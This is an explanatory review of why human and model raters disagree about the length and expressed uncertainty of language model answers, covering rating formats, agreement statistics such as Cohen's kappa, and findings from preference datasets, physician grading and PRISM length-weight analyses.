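# Why Evaluators Disagree About Length and Expressed Uncertainty in Language Model Answers

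## How answers are rated and what raters are asked to judge

Much of what developers know about the quality of a language model's answers comes from ratings, in which a person or a second model reads an answer and records a judgement. Raters often disagree about the same answer, partly over its length and how openly it admits doubt. Ratings determine a model's place in public rankings. They also guide the training of later models, so how developers resolve these disagreements affects how those models write.

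A single question can carry most of what follows. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a dataset of human choices between answers, put it among the worked examples for their raters: "When it is 1pm in San Francisco, what time is it in Singapore?" The right answer depends on the date. It is 5 a.m. the next day while San Francisco keeps standard time, and 4 a.m. the next day during daylight saving time. Suppose that somebody asks in January, without mentioning the month, and gets four answers (all invented):

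- Short and plain: "It is 5 a.m. the next day."
- Short and hedged: "Probably 5 a.m. the next day, but I'm not sure: it can shift by an hour with the season."
- Long and plain: "It is 5 a.m. the next day in Singapore. San Francisco is eight hours behind Coordinated Universal Time and Singapore is eight hours ahead of it, so the gap is sixteen hours. Counting sixteen hours on from 1 p.m. takes you past midnight to 5 a.m., and the date moves on by one."
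- Long and hedged: "It is probably 5 a.m. the next day in Singapore, but I can't be sure without the date. In winter San Francisco is eight hours behind Coordinated Universal Time, and Singapore is eight hours ahead of it all year, so the gap is sixteen hours. During daylight saving time in San Francisco the gap is fifteen hours, and the answer would be 4 a.m."

All four answers give an hour that is correct in January. Expressing doubt lengthens the second answer from 7 words to 19. Because doubt takes extra words to express, a rater who rewards or penalizes either length or uncertainty will often do the same to the other.

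### The four rating tasks

In the first kind of task, the rater chooses between two answers to the same prompt. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues asked three to five people to judge each pair. Raters had seven options: they could call either answer slightly better, better or much better, or call neither valid. Wang and colleagues left out a tie to make raters look harder at small differences. Other projects allow ties, including MultiPref, one of two datasets that Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined for the causes of disagreement in *Diverging Preferences* (2025).

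The written instructions matter at least as much as the options. Raters for HelpSteer2-Preference had to weigh four things in order: whether the answer follows the prompt, whether it is correct, how well its format suits the request, and how clear it is. Under correctness, raters should prefer the answer that expresses uncertainty if the question has no definite answer. Needless verbosity counts against an answer only under clarity, the last criterion, and raters should choose an answer for being shorter only when everything else is equal. These rules are unusually explicit, but raters can still disagree about the Singapore question. A rater who thinks it has a definite answer will lean towards the short plain reply, while one who notices the missing date will apply the rule about uncertainty and pick a hedged reply.

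Raters can also score each answer separately. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the earlier dataset on which the preference data builds, raters gave every answer five scores from 0 to 4, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Unlike a choice within one pair, scores allow comparison across prompts. But they are coarser, since two answers can both earn a 3 for helpfulness even though a rater prefers one of them. Researchers can also turn scores into choices. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), a language model scores individual answers from 1 to 5, and the answer with the higher score counts as the winner.

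A rubric is a written list of criteria that the rater judges separately, marking each one as met or not met, or giving it points. *ResearchQA* (2025), a test of scholarly question answering in 75 fields, uses a five-step scale for how fully an answer covers each item. Whoever writes the rubric decides in advance whether detail and expressed doubt earn points. For the Singapore question, a rubric might have three items: gives 5 a.m., says that it is the next day, and mentions daylight saving time. The long plain answer would then score no better than the short plain one, because the rubric has no item for the working.

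The last task is to check correctness against a reference, an answer somebody prepared beforehand. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) does this for mathematics, with a judge who scores one student's solution using a reference answer and gives partial credit for sound steps. Taste can still affect the result, because somebody had to decide what to put in the reference. All four answers pass if the reference is just "5 a.m. the next day", but only the long hedged answer fully matches a reference that lists both hours.

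In *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026), a single language model works through criteria both to score answers from 1 to 5 and to choose between two answers.

### Who rates, and where the ratings go

Crowdworkers are people a company recruits and pays to rate answers, and they usually have no special knowledge of the subject. About 1,000 US-based crowdworkers rated answers for HelpSteer2. MultiPref had 189, and its makers asked about university degrees to identify the experts among them. Experts rate answers when a layperson could not spot a mistake, as in *ResearchQA* or the marking of law exams. Users also rate answers, often by voting on public sites where two models answer the same request. The rater is increasingly an LLM judge, a large language model that a developer prompts to score or compare other models' answers. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) describes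 such judges as stand-ins for human raters in both training and evaluation.

Some ratings are used in leaderboards and benchmark scores. Chatbot Arena, for instance, ranks models by users' votes. Wang and colleagues tested models trained on HelpSteer2 on several benchmarks with different scoring methods. For MT-Bench, an LLM judge scored answers to 80 two-part questions from 1 to 10, and the model's result was the average score. For AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena Hard, a judge compared each answer with one from a fixed rival model, which gave a win rate. For TruthfulQA, the model only assigned probabilities to ready-made answer options, so the length and hedging of its own prose could not affect its score.

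Other ratings go into training, mostly through a reward model, which learns from them to score any answer. If the ratings are choices between two answers, training pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one answer wins. If the ratings are scores, the reward model learns to predict them directly. The developer then has the language model write many new answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People don't read most of these new answers, so the original raters' preference for longer answers, for example, can carry over into the finished model. Zhang and colleagues note that when several people rate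 the same pair, developers commonly keep only the majority's label for training, which discards the minority's view. The same method works when an LLM judge replaces the human raters.

### Length, detail and verbosity

Length is a count of words or characters, which a computer can measure without knowing who will read the answer. Level of detail is how many facts, steps, conditions or examples the answer gives. Longer answers usually give more detail, though an answer can also grow by repeating itself. Verbosity is length beyond what a given reader needs, so judging it means considering both the answer and the reader. The long plain answer about Singapore is verbose for a frequent traveller but perhaps just right for a child with homework on time zones.

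In the HelpSteer2 guidelines, verbosity runs from 0 for the most concise answer possible to 4 for a very long one, relative to what the prompt calls for. Two answers of the same length to different prompts can therefore get different scores. One sample prompt is a yes-or-no question about a paragraph. The answer "No" gets a 0, and a full sentence of eight words gets a 2, the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues told raters to give a 4 whether the extra words were repetition or "rich and insightful detail", so a high score is not necessarily a criticism. Raters score difficulty of language separately, so an answer can be rated as brief and still be too technical for its reader.

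### Five forms of expressed uncertainty

Expressed uncertainty is anything in an answer that signals doubt. It takes at least five forms, and a rater may like one and dislike another.

A *hedge*, such as "I think it's 5 a.m.", weakens a claim without giving a reason or saying by how much. A *stated probability* gives a number, as in "I'm 80% sure that it's 5 a.m." Anyone can check that number over many such answers, since about 80% of them should be right. The match between stated confidence and actual accuracy is called calibration. A *caveat* names a condition or limit, such as "unless daylight saving time is in force", and can be useful even to a reader who has no doubt about the main claim. A *clarifying question*, such as "What date do you mean?", asks the user for missing information. In an *abstention*, the model declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge, unlike in a safety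 refusal, where it may be able to answer correctly.

The hedged answers about Singapore each contain "probably" and a caveat about the season. None of the four answers asks a question or abstains, but instructions to raters have to cover those responses too. Wang and colleagues told raters that a clarifying question may sometimes be the best possible answer, and that a model without internet access should score higher for declining than for making up facts. Labels differ between projects here too. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model sort answers to unclear requests, they called the category for answers that ask for clarification "Refusal", which readers could easily misunderstand.

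### Four readers, four rankings

Now let four people rank the answers about Singapore.

| Reader | Situation | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried user | Wants to phone Singapore today, in January | Short plain, short hedged, long plain, long hedged |
| Expert | Schedules calls between the two cities all year and knows the arithmetic | Short hedged, long hedged, short plain, long plain |
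| Novice | Has never converted a time zone, wants to learn how, and finds exceptions confusing | Long plain, long hedged, short plain, short hedged |
| Correctness checker | Has a reference that lists both hours | Long hedged, short hedged, then the two plain answers tied |

The hurried user needs one number, and any extra words delay it. The expert finds the arithmetic unnecessary but needs the reminder about the season to avoid missing a call in July. The expert therefore ranks the long plain answer last, because it uses fifty-odd words without mentioning that the hour can shift with the season. The novice wants to see the arithmetic. The checker ignores effort and comfort, and gives the short hedged answer partial credit for saying that the hour can shift.

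None of the raters in the table made a mistake. Averaging their four rankings would produce a set of preferences that no real reader holds, and a model trained on that average would write to satisfy those preferences.

### Four sources of disagreement

Raters sometimes make *slips*, judgements they would take back on a second look, for instance after clicking the wrong button or reading "a.m." as "p.m." A difference of *taste* remains after a second look. Two people understand the question the same way and know the same facts, but still want different amounts of explanation.

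Raters can also *read the task differently*. One may take the Singapore question to be about today, and another about any day of the year. Asked to "rate how helpful this is", one rater may imagine the person who asked, while another thinks of readers in general. Professional examiners also do this. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, describes a study of a Thai bar exam in which the grading regulation did not cover a point and examiners split over the same answer. The survey calls the minority's reading defensible.

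The fourth source is *different knowledge* of whether the answer is right. A rater who has forgotten about daylight saving time considers a warning about it a pointless hedge, while a better-informed rater considers it necessary. The first rater's verdict is not a slip, since they would give it again tomorrow, but the dispute is about a fact and checking a calendar could settle it. HelpSteer2 captured some of these differences in knowledge by giving raters a box to mark when they were not confident about an answer's correctness. The box records the rater's own doubt, which is separate from any doubt the answer expresses.

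Separating the sources of disagreement is useful because they have different remedies. A second look removes slips. Clearer instructions can help raters interpret the task the same way, and an expert or a reference can fill gaps in knowledge, but more care will not resolve differences in taste. In real data the sources are hard to separate. Zhang and colleagues sort disagreements into ten causes under four headings: unclear tasks, style of response, refusals, and errors in the answers. They allow a single pair of answers to have several causes.

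### Measuring agreement

Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which raters give the same score to the same thing. The traditional measure, as McHugh (2012), in *Interrater reliability*, explains, is percent agreement: the number of matching scores divided by the total. The statistician Jacob Cohen saw a difficulty with it, which McHugh also recounts. Raters who do not know the right score and merely guess will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for that:

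κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose that two raters each judge the same 100 pairs, and that every pair has one long and one short answer.

| | Rater 2 prefers long | Rater 2 prefers short |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 prefers long | 50 | 10 |
| Rater 1 prefers short | 20 | 20 |

The two raters agree on 50 + 20 = 70 of the 100 pairs, so observed agreement is 0.70. Rater 1 prefers the long answer in 60% of pairs and Rater 2 in 70%. If their choices were independent, both would pick the long answer in 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of pairs and the short one in 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%, so chance agreement is 0.54. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35.

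A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce; negative values are possible. Values from 0.21 to 0.40 are commonly called "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but these cut-offs are only a convention. For ordered scales, researchers often use quadratic-weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of the gap between the two ratings. A disagreement between 0 and 4 then counts sixteen times as much as one between 0 and 1.

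Kappa can be low even when raters rarely disagree. If two raters each prefer the long answer in 90 of 100 pairs, they would be expected to agree on 82 pairs by chance, so if they agree on exactly 82, their kappa is zero. Kappa also doesn't show why raters disagree. The 0.35 above would be the same whether Rater 2 had been careless or had read every answer closely and wanted more explanation.

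## How often raters disagree, and how much of it is noise

In the two datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined, raters disagreed on 39% and 24% of preference pairs. A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, along with each rater's preference between them. Zhang and colleagues count a pair as a *diverging preference* if raters chose opposite answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference, which excludes pairs on which every rater had at most a slight preference.

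| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | about 10,000 | about 12,000 |
| Raters per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Diverging preferences | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with a strong preference on each side | 11% | 15% |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |

HelpSteer2 contains separate scores for each answer, so Zhang and colleagues subtracted one answer's helpfulness score from the other's to get a preference. They treated a gap of one point as a slight preference and anything larger as a strong one. They also restored the high-disagreement pairs that had been dropped from HelpSteer2's public release. Both kappas indicate "fair" agreement.

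Raters disagreed more often in MultiPref but more strongly in HelpSteer2. Pairs where raters strongly preferred opposite answers make up less than a third of MultiPref's diverging pairs and well over half of HelpSteer2's.

The percentage of pairs on which raters split also depends on the number of raters. Suppose each rater independently has a one-in-five chance of picking the less popular answer on every pair. Two raters will then split on 32% of pairs, three on 48% and four on 59%. A project with two raters per item will therefore report fewer splits than one with four, even if the raters are equally reliable.

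### What the disagreements were about

Zhang and colleagues identified ten causes of disagreement by reading 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset. Three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to measure their agreement. Their kappa on the full set of causes for a pair was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, near the top of the "moderate" band.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
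|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Errors | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Safety refusals | 16% | 0% |
| Compliance against refusal | 5% | 4% |
| Capability refusals | 4% | 4% |

Each column adds up to about 160% because a pair can have several causes. Verbosity is the most common cause in both datasets. The category is broader than length, since it covers how much detail and explanation a rater wants, and how many examples. One pair in this category answers a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, with answers of 356 and 53 words.

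Zhang and colleagues conclude from this coding that most disagreement reflects individual preference, with annotation error playing a smaller part. The coding only loosely supports this. The coders never asked raters for their reasons, and a visible difference in length may not have affected a rater's choice. They also coded only diverging pairs, so we don't know how often they would have found a difference in detail where raters agreed. The samples are also small. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether the shares come from the 100 pairs or the 50. If they come from the 50, the 38% for verbosity is 19 pairs, with a sampling error of about 13 percentage points either way.

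The list has no category for disagreements over hedging, such as an "I think", a stated probability or a caveat. The closest category is capability refusals, which are a form of abstention. In the example for that category, a user typed a garbled sum; one answer called it impossible to evaluate and the other offered a possible interpretation. Unclear tasks are also close, because a model can respond to them with a clarifying question. The short answer about the necklace opens by calling the choice a matter of personal preference. Some raters may have disliked it for being noncommittal, but the coding would show only verbosity. So the table can't be used to compare length with expressed uncertainty as a source of disagreement.

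### Physicians grading medical answers

HealthBench, a benchmark for health advice from language models, includes some criteria that directly concern hedging. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, each recording whether one answer met one criterion. The judgements covered 29,511 combinations of an answer and a criterion, 94.1% of which had exactly two graders. The graders disagreed on 22.5% of these combinations.

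HealthBench's 22.5% split rate is lower than MultiPref's 39% at least partly because HealthBench has fewer raters per item and a high pass rate. Physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so two graders deciding at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases. If we treat every case as having two graders, the 22.5% split rate gives a kappa of about 0.36, in the same range as the kappas for the two preference datasets.

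Physicians disagreed least on the hedging cluster (19.2%) and most on context seeking (30.0%), which concerns whether the model asks for information it lacks. They were applying a written criterion whose author had already decided what the answer should do about uncertainty, so the low rate for hedging doesn't show that they agree about hedging in general. A physician can agree that an answer meets a hedging criterion and still find it annoying to read. The rates are also not adjusted for chance agreement, so a cluster in which nearly every answer passes will have few splits even if the graders are careless.

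A second result explains more about why graders split. In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged some of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty involved, and Borgohain and Mariathas compared split rates across 8,526 of these cases:

| Kind of uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Split rate | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | (baseline) |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
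| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Graders split on 28% of prompts with missing context and 13.2% of prompts with no uncertainty. The odds of a split (split cases divided by unanimous ones) are therefore 0.39 and 0.15, or about 2.55 times as high when context is missing. Genuine medical ambiguity made no detectable difference. Physicians can apparently agree on how to grade an answer when medicine has no settled view, but they disagree more when they don't know enough about the patient. The Singapore question has the same defect because it leaves out the date. However, the tags account for only about 3.4% of the variation in whether graders split, so most disagreements have some other cause.

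### How a small rater component can hide opposite tastes

Borgohain and Mariathas also divided the variance of the grades, a measure of how much the grades differ from one another, by source. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of it, and differences between grading criteria for 15.8%. Neither explains the remaining 81.8%, called the residual.

The residual includes both disagreement between graders and differences in quality between answers that both graders notice, because the statistical model has no term for the answer itself. The proportions can be roughly estimated from the split rate. With two graders per case, the variance within cases is half the split rate, or about 0.11 out of a total of 0.18. So roughly three-fifths of the variance comes from physicians grading the same case differently, and about a fifth from differences between answers on which they agree.

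The 2.4% shows that physicians pass answers at similar overall rates, but they may still apply different standards. Suppose two raters grade the same 100 answers, half of them long and half short. If Rater A passes only the long answers and Rater B passes only the short ones, both pass 50, but they disagree on all 100.

| | Rater A passes | Rater B passes | Cases on which they split |
|---|---|---|---|
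| 50 long answers | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 50 short answers | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Total | 75 | 75 | 50 |

Each rater passes 75% of the answers, so the rater component is zero. The criterion component is also zero because there is only one criterion, so all the variance goes into the residual. Yet the raters disagree on half the answers, and every disagreement comes from a difference in taste that would recur if they rated the answers again.

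If the two raters instead ignored the answers and passed each one with 75% probability, the rater component would again be zero, apart from sampling error, and all the variance would be residual. The decomposition is therefore the same for a stable difference in taste as for pure chance.

The effect of length can go undetected in the same way. Raters A and B disagree on half of the long answers and half of the short ones, so length doesn't predict whether they will disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas found no significant link between length and disagreement in HealthBench (p = 0.34). This could be because the physicians don't care about length, or because their preferences for longer and shorter answers cancel out.

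Borgohain and Mariathas adopt the terms that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use for these sources of variation in *Noise* (2021). *Level noise* is a difference in overall leniency, *pattern noise* is a difference in how raters react to particular cases, and *occasion noise* is variation in one person's judgement of the same case at different times. Raters A and B differ only in pattern noise, so by these definitions even a lasting taste for long answers counts as noise. Borgohain and Mariathas could not separate pattern noise from occasion noise, because no physician graded the same case twice. They cite a study in which pathologists reread breast biopsies and, for atypia, a borderline finding, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

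Other data do show stable differences between people. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) proposes a statistical framework for human labelling. In its case study, disagreement came mainly from annotators' consistent tendencies and from particular annotators regularly siding with or against each other. Item ambiguity alone could not explain it. One case study is not enough to establish whether the same holds for language model answers, but it shows that a model with terms for how individual raters interact can capture structure that a simpler model would leave in the residual.

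### Ratings that may not be preferences

Researchers who want to preserve disagreement usually assume that a rating reflects a considered view. Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, prefers the word "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that two views cannot both hold. She separates variation from errors such as attention slips, and assumes that people usually give their best judgement.

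Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question that assumption. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, then answered differently when asked again months later. Political scientists call such responses *non-attitudes*. In other cases, people have relevant views but form a judgement on the spot, based on whatever the wording brings to mind. If ratings of model answers are similar, a developer who preserves every rater's "preference" may be preserving responses that don't reflect stable views.

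Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets, with scales of roughly 0 to 100, for pairs of similar items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. They found 136 among 683 pairs (19.9%) in PRISM, where people scored chatbot answers, and 240 among 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms, where people scored how harmful it would be to answer a request. Some of the 240 gaps in PluriHarms may be reasonable judgements rather than inconsistency, because the matching there was looser. The researchers say that four of the seven prompt pairs differ in ways that matter for harm. In one, the first prompt asks how a school records grades and the second asks what personal details it keeps.

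In 44 PRISM cases, one person scored exactly the same answer from the same model more than once. One rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to a polite reply to "Hello". Another gave 89 and then 15 to an accurate explanation of whether one can bury a geocache. A third gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, in which the model claimed no strong opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the rater could have seen that answer as balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. A hedged answer can be read in the same two ways, so one person may judge the same expression of uncertainty differently on different occasions.

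Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, 4 as failures of measurement and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These counts don't measure how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general, because the 44 cases were chosen for being inconsistent. The classification also depended on the researchers' view of whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about, say, a greeting.

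The 19.9% for PRISM is uncertain too. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent cases involved identical answers. In the other 71 the wording differed, and a rater may have had a good reason to score the answers differently. An appendix reports a much higher rate at the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs, and does not explain the gap. The rate there is almost the same for loosely similar prompts (54.0%) as for the most similar ones (54.8%). If unsteady raters were the main cause, one would expect the rate to fall as the items became more alike.

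Three of the seven PluriHarms pairs are a cleaner test, because the researchers judged the two prompts in each pair to be the same request in different words. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a dangerous request about a nuclear reactor and 0 to a rewording of it.

In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, so the inconsistent ratings did not cancel out. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. For this analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by how widely a person's scores varied within one theme, such as privacy, so a rater who sees real differences between prompts on the same theme could also look inconsistent. The scores concern harm, so they don't show whether inconsistent raters also lean towards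 longer or more confident answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete answers is often easier than answering a question about abstract values, and that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Their doubts about ratings apply most to close calls, where tastes in length and hedging are likely to decide the outcome.

### Repeat ratings by the same person

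The most direct way to separate taste from noise is to show raters the same pair again, after enough time for them to forget their first choice. Raters A and B from the example above would repeat all their verdicts, while the two raters who pass answers by chance would match their own earlier verdicts only 62.5% of the time.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like answers that draw on a chatbot's memory of them, ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs of answers again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases. When they had first called an answer "much better", they chose it again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better". Some of the changes may have been to "about the same", which the scale allowed, rather than to the other answer.

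With a self-agreement rate of 68%, people who want the same thing can often disagree. Suppose a person's ratings match their settled preference 80% of the time. They will repeat an earlier choice 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, and two people with identical preferences will agree with each other equally often. Four such people would split on 59% of pairs, more than the 39% that Zhang and colleagues found in MultiPref.

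The calculation shows that a high split rate is weak evidence of different tastes unless somebody has also measured how often raters agree with themselves. It doesn't show that noise caused MultiPref's disagreements, because it relies on a small sample of ten people, whose pairs differed mainly in the use of personal memories. Zhang and colleagues also excluded pairs with only slight preferences, which are the ones people most often change their minds about.

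Raters may be more consistent when they describe answers than when they choose between them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they rated 24 pairs again with the answers in reverse order, they gave exactly the same rating 16 times for overall similarity, 18 times for form and 19 times for meaning. The average change was a third of a point or less. If the same holds for length, a rater could consistently judge the same answer to be wordier but change their mind about which one they prefer.

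Raters can also change their minds without making a mistake. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) separates rater error from the effect of forcing raters to choose one option when more than one could reasonably apply. Someone who finds the short and the long Singapore answers equally good may pick one today and the other next week. Allowing ties would let them record that they have no preference.

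Repeats are fairly cheap to collect. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that 5 to 8% of each rater's items should be repeats, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and that each rater should see at least 15 to 20 repeats. In their example, adding 5% to a job of 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each costs $250. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark for robots that adapt to individual people, repeats the same 20 scenarios for every participant, which makes their consistency scores comparable. To learn about length and hedging, a developer would have to repeat pairs that differ in those traits and little else. None of the repeat tests described here selected pairs this way.

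A rater may be perfectly consistent for reasons other than taste. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who takes "helpful" to mean informative and someone who takes it to mean emotionally supportive could each give the same ratings every time. Gaps in a rater's knowledge can also produce consistent ratings. Repeated ratings can identify which disagreements are stable, but explaining them requires asking the raters how they understood the question and what they believed to be true.

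## Why raters differ over length and detail

Zhang and colleagues coded verbosity more often than any other cause of disagreement between raters, but their coding could not show how much each rater liked or disliked length. To measure that, researchers need repeated ratings from the same people, and those people need to see several answers to each prompt. PRISM, the collection of chatbot ratings in which Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent scores, meets both requirements. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used it in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* to estimate each rater's *length weight*, which is how much the rater's score rises or falls as an answer gets longer while the other measured features stay the same.

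### Length weights in PRISM

Crowdworkers produced the PRISM ratings in late 2023. They first scored how much various qualities of a chatbot's answers mattered to them, including factuality, creativity and safety, and then typically held about six conversations. Up to four models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 of these answers, from 21 models and 1,396 participants.

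Simply comparing the scores of long and short answers would be misleading, because generous raters might happen to ask questions that need long answers. Chen and colleagues instead compared answers to the same prompt with each other, using a regression of this form:

score = conversation effect + sum of (weight × feature) + model effect + position effect + error

The conversation effect accounts for everything the answers to one prompt share, including the topic and the rater's leniency. If a generous rater gives a long answer 90 and a short one 80, and a strict rater gives them 40 and 30, both contribute the same ten-point gap. The model effect accounts for some models being more popular than others, and the position effect accounts for where an answer appeared on the screen. The regression has twelve features, all calculated from the text. Length is the logarithm of the word count, so going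 from 25 to 50 words counts as much as going from 50 to 100.

| Feature | Rating points per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Caution phrases, such as "be careful" | +0.05 |
| Refusals and disclaimers, such as "as an AI" | −2.14 |

Length had the largest weight of the twelve features. The regression does not include a measure of correctness, so longer answers may have scored higher because they contained more useful information, and padding an answer might not raise its score. In later turns, where participants rated two answers from the same model, the length weight was still positive but smaller, at 1.84 points. Model and position effects account for 19.5% of the variation between answers to the same prompt, and adding all twelve features raises this to 25.6%, which leaves most of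 the variation unexplained.

The length weight rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation increase in prompt length, and was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in conversations on a subject of the participant's choice. Longer prompts may contain more for the model to address, and a one-sentence answer to a controversial question can easily leave out a side.

The weight people gave to length also varied from person to person. Measured against the spread of each person's own ratings, it averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people rate longer answers lower, and another 9% reward length more than twice as strongly as the average person. The standard deviation between one person's conversations was also 0.17. With both kinds of variation combined, length would count against an answer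 in about one conversation in six.

### What people ask for and what they reward

None of the qualities in PRISM's opening survey concerned length, but participants could comment on each conversation in their own words. Chen and colleagues searched these comments with a set of text rules and found that 7% of participants asked at least once for shorter answers and 24% for longer ones. Both figures are probably too low, because an independent coder's check of a sample suggested that the rules missed around four-fifths of all requests. About three-quarters of the requests the rules did flag were real.

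Participants who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations had lower length weights, and those who asked for longer answers had higher ones. According to the regression, someone who asked for shorter answers in every other conversation would have a length weight 6.16 points lower than someone who never mentioned length, which is enough to cancel the average preference. This is an extrapolation, because most participants made no such request. The link was weaker but still clear when Chen and colleagues used only requests from earlier conversations. Requests in the same conversation, which participants wrote after rating the answers, had no detectable link with that conversation's length weight.

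How participants ranked the surveyed qualities against one another did not predict their length weights. Those who cared most about factuality, for example, were no more likely than others to reward length. The absolute scores had one unexpected link with length weights. Participants who thought it more important for a model to reflect their values rewarded length less.

Still, participants who said they valued a quality gave higher scores to models that other participants had rated highly on it. But these stated priorities had almost no relation to the text features that Chen and colleagues had chosen to represent each quality, such as the number of caution phrases for safety. So when a user says they value "helpful" answers, a developer learns something about which models the user will like, but very little about how long the answers should be. Asking users about length directly would probably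 work better.

### Predicting one person's choices

The differences between people are hard to use because each person rated so few answers. Chen and colleagues randomly split each participant's conversations in half and estimated the length weight in each half. The correlation between the two estimates was 0.018, so an estimate from one half barely predicted the other. The correlation would be low even if people had stable tastes. In simulations with differences between people as large as those in the main analysis, it was only 0.044, because half of a typical participant's history is about three conversations.

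The evidence that the differences are stable comes from a statistical model of all participants together, which can show that people vary without identifying what each person prefers. A second method with fewer assumptions gave a much less precise estimate and could not rule out that everyone gives length the same weight.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether personal information helps predict which of two answers a participant will score higher. They began with a pooled model, which uses the same weights for everybody. It ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly in conversations held out from fitting.

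| Change to the pooled model | Change in accuracy, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Add requests about length and formatting | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Add the person's taste for particular models | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Add the person's own feature weights | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
| Add stated priorities | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
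| Use a more flexible pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

The most useful personal information improved accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, or about one extra correct pair in 770. Demographics made predictions worse. A more flexible model of the average rater helped far more than any information about the individual. Personal feature weights slightly improved predictions of the scores, but not of which answer would win. These results are discouraging for personalized reward models that have only a handful of ratings per user, though they don't show how much a longer history could help.

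PRISM's age and design also limit how far the results apply. The models date from late 2023, sessions were short, and a cap on answer length cut off 12.9% of answers mid-sentence. The median answer was 57 words, about as long as the long plain answer about Singapore. The 5.56 points therefore mostly reflect choices between a sentence or two and a paragraph or two, and people who prefer 100 words to 30 may not prefer 1,000 to 300.

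### Length as a sign of quality

Readers often can't check whether an answer is accurate or complete. In psychology's lens model of judgement, people infer hidden qualities from observable cues. Length is easy to observe, and a long answer may seem to cover more of the question or to have taken more effort.

PRISM supports part of this explanation. After each conversation, participants rated the qualities of the answer they had scored highest. The longer that answer was compared with its rivals, the more "factual and informative" they considered it, and the more viewpoints they thought it summarized. Both links were small, at 0.09 standard deviations for each standard deviation of length. The density of names and numbers in the text, a rough measure of information density, had almost no link with the "factual and informative" rating (0.01). This evidence doesn't prove that readers mistake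 length for accuracy, because the survey combined "factual" and "informative" in one item, and a longer answer may really be more informative. PRISM had no question about effort, so it doesn't test that part of the explanation.

People may not realize that they are relying on length. PRISM participants also said how much each quality had mattered in their choice, and these reasons closely followed how well they thought the answer did on the same quality (a standardized association of 0.55). Their association with actual differences in length was only 0.03. A participant may sincerely say that they chose an answer for being informative, even if it seemed informative because it was long.

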